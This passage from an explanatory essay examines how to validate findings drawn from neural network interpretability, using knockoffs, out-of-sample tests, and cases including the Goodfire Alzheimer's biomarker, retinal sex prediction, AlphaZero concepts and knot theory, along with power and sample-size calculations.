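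The mismatch might still do little damage. *Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018) shows that the method tolerates small errors in the assumed distribution. *Asymptotic FDR Control with Model-X Knockoffs* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, Gaussian knockoffs control the FDR in large samples if the importance scores depend only on averages, variances and correlations, as some regression coefficients do. On HIV mutations, which are yes-or-no data and not bell-shaped, the error rate stayed near its target of 0.2 in almost all cases. Fan and colleagues suspect that scores which use other aspects of the data require better copies. A researcher could test this for SAE features by keeping the real activations, inventing an outcome that depends on 50 known features plus noise, running the whole procedure and counting the false selections. If the share of selections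 that are false averages well above 10% over a hundred invented outcomes, the Gaussian copies are not good enough.

Enkhbayar's result also comes from a single random seed. Knockoffs are generated randomly, and *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) warns that two runs on the same data may select very different features. *Derandomizing Knockoffs* (2020) repeats the procedure with new knockoffs and keeps the features selected often enough. *Derandomized knockoffs* (2022) turns each run's result into a numerical measure of evidence, averages these measures across runs (50 in its simulations), and selects features from the averages while still controlling the FDR. Either method would add modestly to the work of training an SAE, but they wouldn't address the SAE's own seed, which can change many of the features before the knockoffs are made.

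Enkhbayar reports accuracy only on the training data. A predictor with 129 inputs can fit some chance patterns in that data, so its training accuracy doesn't show how well the selected features would predict sentiment in new texts.

The first cut, to 512 features, is statistically harmless if it used only how active the features were and ignored sentiment. But it left 98% of the SAE untested, including all the rarer features, which are more likely to contain an unfamiliar pattern. The procedure also did not show that the 383 features it tested but did not select are noise. They may be related to sentiment too weakly to detect, duplicate another feature, or represent something else, such as tense. The method therefore cannot fully answer the title's question of which features are real. A selected feature is probably associated with the sentiment labels, but interventions are needed to test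 whether the model uses it to process sentiment.

A newer method builds the comparison into a neural network. Liao, Shi and Xie (2026), in *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks*, feed both the variables and their knockoffs into a network and train it repeatedly, increasing the penalty on its weights each time. A variable counts as important if its weights stay nonzero under a heavy penalty. One version trains the network many times and takes a vote, so the result depends less on any single run. The method selects among a network's input variables, but a researcher could use the strengths of SAE features as the inputs. Their way of constructing knockoffs needs at least twice as many observations as variables, or 65,536 texts for Enkhbayar's full SAE. It too matches only correlations and variances.

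### Testing the description instead of the feature

HypotheSAEs, a method that Movva and colleagues published in 2025, uses an SAE to propose hypotheses and leaves the SAE out of the final test. To learn what makes people click on headlines, it works as follows:

1. Train an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines.
2. Select the features that best predict clicks.
3. Have a language model describe each selected feature in words, such as "mentions being surprised".
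4. On separate headlines, have a language model mark which ones fit each description. Test whether the marks predict clicks, with a correction for the number of hypotheses.

The correction in the last step covers perhaps 20 descriptions instead of thousands of features. The design also makes many of the SAE's faults less dangerous. A feature that depends on the seed or has the wrong label may produce a poor hypothesis, but the hypothesis then has to predict clicks on new headlines without using the feature. If "mentions being surprised" predicts clicks there, it doesn't matter whether the SAE feature responded to surprise.

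A failure is harder to interpret, because the feature may still predict clicks under a better description. The marks can also be systematically wrong. If the language model tends to mark headlines that contain exclamation points as surprised, the test may show an effect of surprise that is really due to punctuation. Having people mark a sample of the headlines would reveal this.

### Associations that pass every correction

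All these methods guard against chance correlations, but the camera feature's correlation with yield is not due to chance. A correlation of 0.71 across ten thousand fields is about 100 standard errors from zero, well above the 4.6 required by a Bonferroni correction for 10,000 features. The feature would also pass a test on a random half of the fields, because both halves contain both cameras. More data makes such errors more likely. With a million fields, a confounder that produces a correlation of only 0.01 puts a feature 10 standard errors from zero.

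Sesia and colleagues describe the same problem in genetics. Suppose a study of blood fats mixes people from Europe and Africa, whose diets differ. Every genetic variant that is more common in one population will be associated with blood fats, even if it has no effect on them. Knockoffs help because they test whether a variant adds information about blood fats beyond that in hundreds of thousands of others, which already reveal a person's ancestry. In the crop network, they would likewise tend to reject a feature that predicts yield only because it accompanies the camera feature. But they would select the camera feature itself if no other feature carried the same information about the region.

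According to *Searching for consistent associations with a multi-environment knockoff filter* (Li, Sesia and colleagues, 2021), tests of this kind can mislead when a confounder is unmeasured, the sample differs from the population of interest, or the observations depend on each other in unexpected ways. The paper therefore develops a version of knockoffs that selects a feature only if it is associated with the outcome in every one of several environments, such as regions or populations. Running ordinary knockoffs in each environment and keeping the features on every list doesn't control the false discovery rate. For example, a feature that matters in only one of two regions can appear on both lists because of a single false positive in the other region.

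If the fields are grouped into environments by satellite, the camera feature is constant within each environment and can't be selected. A feature that tracks deep soil could still pass as evidence for watering, because deep soil goes with moisture and good harvests in both the valley and the uplands.

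## Testing the finding on data collected elsewhere

A farm in another country has different soil, and its data come from a different satellite and a different person weighing the grain. If wetter fields yield more there too, the pattern is probably not an artifact of how the first ten thousand records were collected.

### Turning a feature into a measurement

The test has four steps:

1. Restate the finding as a quantity that people can measure without the network. "The moisture feature is strong" might become "the top 10 cm of soil holds more water in May".
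2. Write down the whole analysis before seeing the new data, including which fields to exclude and what result would count as failure.
3. Obtain data from another place, instrument and year that nobody has used to train the network or form the hypothesis.
4. Run the analysis once and report the result, whatever it is.

The first step makes a failure easier to interpret. Suppose the researcher runs the crop network on pictures from a new satellite and the feature no longer predicts yield. Moisture may not matter there, or the network may misread unfamiliar pictures. Soil sensors avoid the second problem. But a failure with sensors may only mean that their readings match the feature poorly, as with the descriptions in HypotheSAEs.

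The second step stops the researcher from running many versions of the test and reporting the best. Choosing among three depths, four months and two definitions of yield already allows 24 versions.

### Why a random split is a weak test

Researchers often test a network on a random part of their dataset that they held back from training. This exposes a network that has memorised its examples, but both parts share the same cameras, places and recording habits. Ng, Masarone and colleagues (2023), in *The benefits and pitfalls of machine learning for biomarker discovery*, warn that a result from one sample of patients may not hold for others.

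The camera feature shows how much worse a finding can do on data collected elsewhere. Predicting each satellite's average yield halves the mean squared error from 4.5 to 2.25, and a test on a random half of the fields would show the same gain. Suppose that in another country the first satellite photographs the uplands and the second the valleys, with the same yields as before. Every prediction is then off by a further 3 tonnes, and the error rises to 3² + 2.25 = 11.25, compared with 4.5 for predicting the overall average for every field.

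Ophthalmologists can't tell a person's sex from photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, but networks can. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, trained a network on 173,819 images from UK Biobank, a large British health study. They split the data by date, so that the network was trained on earlier photographs and tested on later ones, and kept all images of each person in the same part. The AUROC was 0.93 and the accuracy 86.5%. On 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital, taken with a different camera, accuracy fell to 78.6%.

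Most of that drop seems to come from eye disease. At Moorfields the network was right about 85.4% of eyes with a healthy fovea, the spot of sharpest vision, and only 69.4% of the others. The change of hospital and camera may therefore have reduced accuracy very little, although the 85.4% is uncertain by about 6 points either way because it is based on 144 eyes. Korot and colleagues point out that both datasets are British and anonymised, so some people may appear in both.

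Data from a new site can expose a shortcut only if the shortcut fails there. *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020) mentions a whimsical suggestion that networks predicting sex from photographs of the retina detect traces of mascara. A second hospital would not expose this shortcut if its female patients wear mascara too, but photographs of small children might.

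Dieck and colleagues used the same approach to test a more serious idea. In women with two X chromosomes, each cell switches one of them off, and which one varies from cell to cell. This could leave a mosaic pattern in the retina that men lack. People with Turner syndrome are female but have only one X chromosome, so they can't have the pattern. The network still classified 33 of 36 photographs of their eyes as female, so Dieck and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that it relied on the pattern.

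### An Alzheimer's marker tested on 25 people

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published in January 2026, tests a finding from inside a neural network on data from new patients. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, and its partner Prima Mente builds AI models of human biology. The network, Pleiades, has 7 billion weights and was trained on human DNA, including the fragments that dying cells release into the blood. Its training data also included methylation, chemical marks on DNA that help control which genes are active.

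Prima Mente trained a classifier on Pleiades's activations to recognise Alzheimer's disease from the blood of 81 people in an Oxford study. About half had the disease, and the two groups were similar in age and sex. Goodfire then trained a sparse autoencoder on the network's last layer and used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the performance, and all nine correlated strongly with the length of the DNA fragments. This was unexpected because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation. Researchers already used fragment length to look for cancer, but had not systematically tried it for Alzheimer's.

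Goodfire next built a test that doesn't need Pleiades:

1. Take seven measures of fragment length, such as the average, in each of 354 regions of the genome. This gives 7 × 354 = 2,478 candidates.
2. Within each person, replace the values of a measure with their ranks across the regions.
3. Redraw the training group at random 100 times, with some people appearing more than once and others not at all. Keep the measures that the selection procedure picks in at least 90 of the redraws. Eleven remained.
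4. Fit a logistic regression to these 11 measures and test it on 25 people from another cohort, OPTIMA.

Goodfire put methylation, and estimates of which cell types the DNA came from, through the same selection procedure. The results for the 25 people were:

| Measures used | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
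| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Data from the 81 people in the first study had already been used to train the classifier, form the hypothesis and choose the 11 measures, so the independent evidence comes from these 25 people. The interval for fragment length excludes 0.5, which is some evidence that the measures do better than guessing, but it includes 0.56, which would be useless for diagnosis.

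Goodfire says that fragment length generalises better than the other measures. The difference between fragment length and methylation is 0.78 − 0.55 = 0.23, and the widths of their intervals imply standard errors of about 0.10 and 0.13. If these errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.10² + 0.13²) ≈ 0.16, and its 95% interval would run from about −0.09 to 0.55, which includes zero.

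Overlapping intervals don't show that two methods are equally good. Both classifiers were tested on the same people, so their errors may be correlated, which would make the estimate of the difference more precise. With a correlation of 0.5, the interval for the difference would just exclude zero. Redrawing the 25 people many times and computing the difference between the two AUROCs each time would show whether it does.

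The evidence that the combined model improves on fragment length is weaker, because the gain is 0.06. Goodfire also tried two other combinations, which scored 0.84 and 0.83. With six classifiers tested on the same 25 people, the best score is probably somewhat too high.

Sample handling could produce a false result here. If blood stands too long before a laboratory separates out the cells, white blood cells break open and release long pieces of DNA into the sample. Suppose patients gave blood at a busy clinic, where it stood before processing, and healthy volunteers gave blood at a research centre that processed it at once. Fragment length would then distinguish the two groups even if the disease had no effect on it.

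Ranking gives partial protection against handling errors. If three regions have average lengths of 160, 165 and 170, an error that adds 10 to each leaves their order unchanged, but one that adds 12 to the first alone moves it from the bottom of the ranking to the top. The second cohort also helps, because a handling difference found only in the first study should not predict disease in the other. But OPTIMA is the Oxford Project to Investigate Memory and Ageing, so both cohorts come from the same city, and clinics there may have shared some handling habits.

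Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may track the disease or only correlate with a confounder, and that establishing a biological mechanism would take laboratory experiments. It also lists the small sample and the narrow range of people and places as limitations.

The classifier scored 0.51 on data from a Parkinson's study, with an interval of 0.41–0.62. Goodfire takes this as a sign that the measures may be specific to Alzheimer's, but a classifier that relied on a quirk of how the Oxford samples were handled would also fail on Parkinson's data from elsewhere. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would need blood samples from Alzheimer's and Parkinson's patients that the same laboratory had handled in the same way.

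Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, which announced a $150 million funding round, called the result "the first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data. The evidence doesn't yet support "major finding". The research post uses a more modest phrase, "hypothesis triage", which fits well because the SAE drew attention to a kind of measurement that researchers had neglected, and a small test gave them reason to continue.

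Goodfire said in January that validation in larger cohorts was under way, but no results seem to have appeared by early December 2026. Its page for customers, *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*, describes the markers as still undergoing experimental validation, and Goodfire promises a publication there. The trade magazine GEN reports that Prima Mente is using Pleiades in a clinical study called SANDBOX at 15 British sites. If that study also records fragment lengths, it could test the markers on samples handled in much more varied ways.

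A new marker also has to provide information that existing ones don't. According to Rutgers Brain Health Institute's *FDA Clears Fourth New Blood Test to Diagnose Alzheimer’s* (2026), the FDA had cleared four blood tests for the disease by September 2026, the first in May 2025.

### Fourteen hypotheses about the retina

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, used larger test sets than Goodfire and tested their hypotheses twice. They trained a network to predict sex from retinal photographs. Its AUROC was 0.73 on held-out images from a Vancouver hospital and 0.66 on those from a public collection. A network trained on shuffled labels did no better than guessing.

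They then studied saliency maps and pictures that an algorithm had altered to shift the network's prediction toward male or female. Blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, seemed more prominent in the "male" pictures. From these observations they listed 14 differences that software could measure, each with a predicted direction. Their saliency method included Guided Backpropagation, which had failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation tests. That failure doesn't undermine the results, because the later tests compared men's and women's eyes without using the network.

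The first test used 100 new photographs, and nine hypotheses advanced to a second test with 400 more. Five were still significant in the second test after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. The table gives effect sizes, calculated as the difference between the male and female averages divided by the standard deviation. A minus sign marks a difference in the direction opposite to the one hypothesized.

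| Predicted difference in men | 100 images | 400 images | Survived? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| More nodes in the vessel network | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Greater total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| More vessel cover, upper quadrant near the temple | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Darker area around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Larger optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
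| More vessel cover overall | 0.59 | 0.01 | No |
| Smaller vessel-free zone at the fovea | 0.55 | −0.02 | No |
| More vessel cover, lower quadrant near the temple | 0.51 | −0.05 | No |

Even the five effects that survived shrank to about a third of their original size on average. Some shrinkage is normal because, with about 50 photographs of each sex, only a measured effect above roughly 0.33 could pass the first test. A true effect of 0.24 could therefore pass only if chance exaggerated it. The fall from 0.98 to 0.30 is larger than such exaggeration would usually cause, so the two sets of photographs may also have differed.

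The evidence for two of the surviving findings, total vessel length and cover in the upper quadrant, is weak. The published *p*-values match one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. One-sided tests are legitimate here because the researchers fixed the direction beforehand, but two-sided tests would double the *p*-values, and only the other three findings would survive. The patient counts also imply that the 500 test photographs came from about 367 people. Two eyes of one person are not independent, so treating them as independent makes the *p*-values somewhat too small.

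The list of nine also has a discrepancy. The text includes vessel cover around the fovea (*p* = 0.028 in the first test) among the nine that passed, but the second test has overall vessel cover in its place. This probably makes little difference to the conclusions, but such slips are easier to catch when a plan states the rule for moving on to the second test.

All 500 photographs in the second test came from the Vancouver hospital that also supplied part of the training data. The test is good evidence that the differences aren't a coincidence, but it doesn't show that they would appear at another hospital or with another camera.

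Delavari and colleagues also taught the differences to 26 ophthalmologists in a session of about 15 minutes. The doctors were shown one male and one female eye and picked the male one 51.6% of the time before training and 65.9% afterwards. These scores can be compared directly with the network's AUROCs of 0.66 and 0.73, because the AUROC is the chance of ranking such a pair correctly. The session included 50 practice pairs with feedback, so the doctors may have learned other clues. In the online quiz by Dieck and colleagues, people who had learned a rule about the angle between vessels scored only 54%, but they judged one picture at a time, which is harder.

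Simple measurements still miss much of what the best networks use. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026), in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, combine 42 measurements, including colours and vessel angles, into an index of sex. Its AUROC was about 0.80 among people over 40 on one Japanese island, while the best published network reached 0.97 on other data. They say the index still needs testing on other populations.

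Delavari's group has since trained two networks on retinal images from people with diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina's blood vessels, in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025). The networks' AUROCs were 0.72 and 0.75. Saliency maps highlighted the centre of the retina in women, and the optic disc and outer vessels in men. The group suggests that women may be more prone to swelling at the centre and men to the growth of abnormal vessels. These are still hypotheses, as the earlier 14 were before anyone tested them by measuring eyes.

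### How large the new dataset should be

Goodfire's result can be used to plan a better test. The interval of 0.56–0.95 extends about 0.195 on either side of its middle. The width of such an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so to narrow it to 0.05 on either side, a researcher would need about

*n* = 25 × (0.195 / 0.05)² ≈ 380 people

This assumes a similar mix of patients and healthy people. If only 38 of the 380 had Alzheimer's, a standard approximation gives an interval of about 0.09 on either side, because the smaller group limits the precision.

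Showing that fragment length beats methylation would take about 100 people if the true difference is 0.23, because a power of 0.8 (2.8 standard errors, as before) requires the standard error to fall from 0.16 to 0.08. But first estimates tend to be too high. If this one shrank to a third, as the retinal effects did, the test would need nine times as many people, about 900. Comparing both methods on the same people could reduce these numbers considerably.

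The number of clinics also matters. Suppose the true AUROC varies between clinics with a standard deviation of 0.05. A study at one clinic then estimates the average across clinics with an uncertainty of about ±0.10, however many patients it recruits. Sampling error for 380 people raises this to ±0.11. If the same 380 people came from 15 clinics, as many as in SANDBOX, the total uncertainty would be less than ±0.06.

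## Confirming the finding by experiment or proof

Data from new places can't rule out a confounder that is present everywhere, such as deep soil that makes fields both wetter and more productive. An experimenter can break the link between soil and moisture by tossing a coin for each plot, watering the plot if it lands heads and sheltering it from rain if it lands tails. The toss doesn't depend on the soil, so both groups will have deep soil about equally often. If moisture itself causes good harvests, as in the water world described earlier, about 80% of the watered plots and 20% of the dry ones will do well. In the soil world, about 50% of each group will. Twenty plots per group would usually be enough to tell which world this is.

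### Predictions that would otherwise be a poor bet

The irrigation trial could show whether watering raises yields and still provide almost no evidence about the network. Agronomists already expect water to help crops, so the trial would probably succeed even if the researcher had misread the network.

A better test uses a prediction that nobody would make without the finding. Suppose the feature predicts yield best when it responds to moisture in early May, while the usual advice is to save water for June. The researcher predicts that a fixed amount of water will raise yields more in May than in June. The trial might have an 80% chance of favouring May if the finding is right and a 10% chance if it is wrong, so a result favouring May would multiply the odds that the finding is right by 8. A prediction that watering raises yields at all might have a 95% chance of success in either case, so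 its success would leave the odds unchanged.

### Comparing a finding with experiments that already exist

Experiments take time and money, so it makes sense to look first for existing results, as Kendiukhov did with the gene-silencing data. Protein researchers can use the large body of data from deep mutational scanning, in which a laboratory makes many variants of one protein and measures how well each works.

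*Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* (2026) used such measurements to check features from ESM-2, a language model trained on protein sequences. The features came from SAEs trained on the model's activations for natural proteins, and their labels, such as "kinase domain", came from biological annotations. Neither the features nor the labels were derived from mutational scanning data. The more positions along the protein at which a mutation lowered a labelled feature's activation, the more function the protein had lost in the laboratory.

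This is a real test, since the measurements could have shown no such relationship. But ESM-2 was already good at predicting which mutations do harm, and a harmful mutation may disturb its activations generally. If the labels are informative, counting silenced labelled features should predict damage better than counting the same number of unlabelled ones, and combining that count with the model's ordinary score should predict damage better than the score alone. In five sets of measurements on kinases, the silencing was concentrated in a region important for these enzymes. That makes the features more credible, though biologists already knew the region was important.

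*InterPLM*, whose features pointed to annotations missing from the Swiss-Prot database, also studied ESM-2. Up to 2,548 features per layer matched a Swiss-Prot concept, compared with at most 46 neurons, and none did when the experimenters shuffled the model's weights. (The shuffled model still had hundreds of features for individual amino acids, so a label like "proline" would not have passed this control.)

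When a feature is active at a site with no annotation, either the annotation is missing or the feature is wrong. Related proteins may help decide which, but curators infer many annotations from similar sequences, so a feature and an annotation could be wrong in the same way about an unusual protein. If the proposed annotation is a zinc-binding site, a laboratory can settle the question by measuring whether the protein binds zinc and whether mutating the site stops the binding.

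A researcher who knows roughly what the existing mutational scans show can also choose the proteins and the definition of "silenced" that suit the hypothesis, perhaps without noticing. A new experiment prevents this if the researcher fixes the prediction first.

### Antibiotics and the fragments that explain them

In *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*, Wong, Zheng and colleagues (2023) tested 39,312 compounds for their effect on the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* and for toxicity to human cells. They trained networks on the results, then used the networks to score about 12 million other compounds.

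To explain why the network scored a molecule highly, the researchers removed parts of it step by step, looking for a small fragment that still scored highly on its own. They called this fragment a rationale. Sometimes several promising compounds shared a rationale, which suggested a structural class, a family of molecules that might work for the same reason.

They then tested 283 compounds in the laboratory, and active compounds were more common in the classes suggested by the rationales. One class worked against strains that resist existing antibiotics and reduced infections in mice. So the predictions passed a test on real bacteria, and the results gave some support for using the explanations to choose which compounds to try.

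Saying that the fragment itself stops the bacteria is a further claim. A network can score a fragment highly because it usually occurs alongside the part of the molecule that stops them. To test the claim, chemists would alter the fragment and keep the rest of the molecule the same, then alter the rest and keep the fragment.

The wording of the claim also matters, because "stops bacteria growing in a dish" is a much weaker claim than "treats infections". Abduljalil, Ataide and Kwan (2026) report in *Antibacterial Drug Discovery* that around 90% of candidate molecules in traditional drug development fail before or during the first phase of human trials, because they are toxic or don't work well enough.

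### Why a hit rate needs a comparison

Suppose a researcher finds a fragment that seems to explain a network's antibiotic predictions, buys 40 high-scoring compounds that contain it, and finds that 12 of them work. A hit rate of 30% sounds impressive. Here are two invented sets of results that both include it:

| How the researcher chose 40 compounds | Active in case A | Active in case B |
|---|---|---|
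| High score, contains the fragment | 12 | 12 |
| Equally high score, lacks the fragment | 11 | 3 |
| Picked at random from the same catalogue | 1 | 1 |

The network is useful in both cases because its choices beat random ones by a wide margin. In case A, high-scoring compounds work about equally often with or without the fragment, so the researcher would have done as well by ignoring the explanation and buying whatever scored highest. In case B, compounds with the fragment work more often than those without it, by 22.5 percentage points, or about 2.7 standard errors.

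A researcher who bought only the first 40 compounds could not tell these cases apart. Even comparing them with the random group might not be enough, since an experienced chemist without the network might also have found 12 active compounds out of 40. Testing whether the network found something chemists didn't know requires comparing its choices with a chemist's.

### Four grandmasters and no control group

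Chess lets researchers test whether people can learn something from a network that plays better than they do. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. When AlphaZero considers a move, it explores many possible continuations. They looked for a direction *v* in its activations that separates the continuation it chose from one it rejected, by minimising

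|*v₁*| + |*v₂*| + …, subject to *v·z⁺ₜ* ≥ *v·z⁻ₜ* at every step *t*

where *z⁺* are the activations along the chosen continuation and *z⁻* those along the rejected one. The minimisation keeps most entries of *v* at zero. Other positions in which the same *v* satisfies these inequalities became puzzles illustrating the concept.

Most of the candidates were useless or already familiar. A test that used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student removed 97.6% of them. A second test removed 27.1% of the rest because directions taken from human games could reconstruct them about as well as directions from AlphaZero's games.

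Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world championship title, then worked through one set of puzzles unaided, studied AlphaZero's continuations for that set, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Each saw three or four concepts, which nobody named or described to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
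| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In a position illustrating one of the concepts taught, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn weakened Black's king, which made it worthwhile for White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop several moves later. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

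Over all 13 concepts, the grandmasters solved an average of 0.85 more puzzles per concept after the lesson. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but this can't be the standard error across concepts. They report that scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Whole-number changes that fit this pattern and average 0.85 have a standard error of at least 0.32. This puts the gain at most 2.7 standard errors from zero, rather than the seven implied by 0.12. That is still fairly good evidence that scores rose.

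It is less clear why they rose, because there was no control group. The second set of puzzles may have been easier by chance. The lesson may also have primed the players to look for strange moves of any kind. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think players at this level are less susceptible to it. Each grandmaster studied different concepts, so a simple control would have been to test each one on a colleague's concepts as well, before and after the lesson. An equal improvement on those puzzles would have suggested priming.

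In the experiment on the artificial student, a control group trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Students that trained on puzzles for one concept improved more than the control group on new puzzles for that concept. But they also improved more on random positions, so part of what they learned was general.

The grandmasters' gains are therefore modest evidence that strong players can learn to anticipate AlphaZero. The scoring assumed that AlphaZero's moves are better. This is reasonable given AlphaZero's strength, but one could check it by having a different program play out both AlphaZero's move and the alternative many times. In a field where no program has a comparable record, agreement with the network would be no evidence that a finding is true.

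### Designing the test

A test of an explanation, such as the antibiotic fragment, needs five things:

1. A prediction fixed in advance, including the lowest dose at which a compound must stop growth to count as active.
2. Comparison candidates chosen without the finding but alike in other respects, such as supplier, molecular size and the network's score.
3. Blinded measurement. Someone else replaces the names with codes and shuffles the order, so that the person judging whether bacteria have grown doesn't know which group a compound belongs to.
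4. Known successes and failures among the samples. If an established antibiotic doesn't work in the experiment either, a negative result says nothing about the new compounds.
5. A report on every candidate, including those that the supplier couldn't deliver or that wouldn't dissolve.

Blinding is harder in a field trial because anyone can see which plots are wet. The person who weighs the grain can still work from numbered sacks. The people who tend the plots should follow a written schedule. Otherwise they might give the watered plots more fertiliser or weed them more carefully, and assigning plots by coin toss doesn't prevent that.

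The comparison group also determines how large the test must be. Suppose 30% of compounds with the fragment are active and 15% of equally high-scoring ones without it. For a power of 0.8, the difference of 0.15 has to be 2.8 standard errors, so each group needs

*n* = 2.8² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.15² ≈ 118 compounds

That makes 236 in total, so the 283 compounds that Wong and colleagues tested would be enough for one such comparison. A researcher who can test only 40 compounds should still divide them between the two groups. The result will be imprecise, but testing only one group would give no information about the difference.

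### Proof, and a conjecture that failed first

In mathematics, a finding read out of a network can be proved without relying on the network. Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, studied knots, which are closed loops in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians describe a knot by its invariants, quantities that stay the same however the loop bends or stretches. Some invariants come from algebra, including a whole number called the signature, and others measure the geometry of the space around the knot. Davies and colleagues suspected an undiscovered connection between the two kinds.

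They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric invariants. It was right for 78% of held-out knots, compared with a baseline of 25%. To see which inputs mattered, they averaged |∂*L*/∂*xᵢ*| over the dataset, which measures how much the network's error *L* changes when input *xᵢ* changes slightly. Three inputs had clearly higher averages than the rest, and a new network given only those three did equally well. The three inputs are the longitudinal translation *λ* and the real and imaginary parts of the meridional translation *μ*. Both translations describe lengths on a surface around the knot.

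The mathematicians combined these into one quantity, the natural slope, which is the real part of *λ*/*μ*. If *λ* = 20 and *μ* = 1 + 2*i*, then *λ*/*μ* = 4 − 8*i* and the slope is 4. The signature turned out to be about half the slope, or 2 in this case, and a linear model that used only the slope matched the network's 78%. They conjectured that the gap is limited by the knot's volume, another geometric invariant:

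|2 × signature − slope| < *c₁* × volume + *c₂*

Several large datasets supported this, including one of about 1.7 million knots and another of about a million. It was false. Davies and colleagues went looking for exceptions among knots made by closing up certain braids, generated some 36,000 of them, and found counterexamples. They then proved a different statement, in which *r* is the injectivity radius, a number that is small when the space around the knot contains very short loops:

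|2 × signature − slope| ≤ *c* × volume / *r*³

The proof starts from the definitions and holds for every hyperbolic knot, the large class to which these geometric measurements apply. No step relies on the network, so the theorem would still be true if the network had got far more than 22% of knots wrong or if the gradients had singled out the three inputs by luck. Trusting the theorem doesn't require rerunning the analysis on random weights, trying another seed or correcting for the number of invariants screened. Those checks would still matter for a claim about what the network computes, which the theorem doesn't address.

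A proof also confirms only the statement proved, and this theorem is weaker than the pattern in the data. Halving *r* makes the permitted gap eight times as large, so the theorem only loosely constrains knots with a tiny *r*. Davies and colleagues note that such knots are uncommon, and they also proved a version that does not depend on *r*.

Davis (2021), in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, objects that the network deserves little of the credit. Only three of about a dozen inputs mattered and the relationship was simple, so conventional statistics would probably have found it. This seems right and is a good reason to try a simple method first, but it doesn't affect whether the theorem is true.

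Davis accepts that the network contributed more to the other result in the same work, which concerns the symmetries of permutations. The network was trained on graphs with up to 362,880 nodes to predict a polynomial that mathematicians associate with each graph. Davies and colleagues found that one type of edge was more common in the parts of the graphs to which the network was most sensitive than in the graphs as a whole, and the pattern persisted over ten retrainings. None of them had expected this, and the network had never received the edge types as input. The pattern led them to a way of splitting each graph into two parts, and they proved that every graph has at least one such split from which a simple formula gives the polynomial.

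They also conjectured that every split of this kind gives the right answer. If true, this would settle a problem that had been open for 40 years. When they published, a computer had checked about three million cases without finding an exception. The first knot conjecture had looked equally safe until someone constructed braids that were counterexamples to it.

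## Choosing how much error a use can tolerate

Different uses tolerate different error rates, so a researcher has to estimate how likely a finding is to be true and compare this with what the intended use requires. A single counterexample disproves a conjecture about knots. A list of compounds for a cheap laboratory test can be 95% wrong and still be useful, because a chemist can test them all and keep the few that work. But doctors can't use a diagnostic rule that is probably false, and physicists can't build on a law that is.

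### The chance that a reported finding is true

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, calculates this chance from the power of the test, its false-positive rate *α*, and the prior odds *R*, which is the number of true hypotheses tested for each false one. Suppose researchers test *F* false hypotheses and *R* · *F* true ones. They will report power · *R* · *F* true findings and *α* · *F* false ones. Dividing one by the other gives

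odds that a reported finding is true = *R* · power / *α*

and the probability is odds / (1 + odds).

Ioannidis applies this to a study that tests 100,000 genetic variants for a link with schizophrenia, of which about ten are truly linked. With a power of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.05, a significant result multiplies the odds that a variant is truly linked by 12, but this raises the probability only from 1 in 10,000 to about 12 in 10,000. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) cites a survey of early research on links between gene variants and common diseases. Of the 166 links studied at least three times, only six replicated consistently.

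A second test can remove most of the false candidates. Suppose a screen of the crop network leaves 100 candidate causes of good harvests, and half of them are real. The researcher tests all 100 on new data, with a power of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.05. On average, 40 of the 50 real causes pass and ten are discarded, while 2.5 of the 50 false ones pass. The test multiplies the odds that a passing candidate is real by 0.8/0.05 = 16, from 1 to 1 up to 16 to 1, which is a probability of 16/17, or about 94%.

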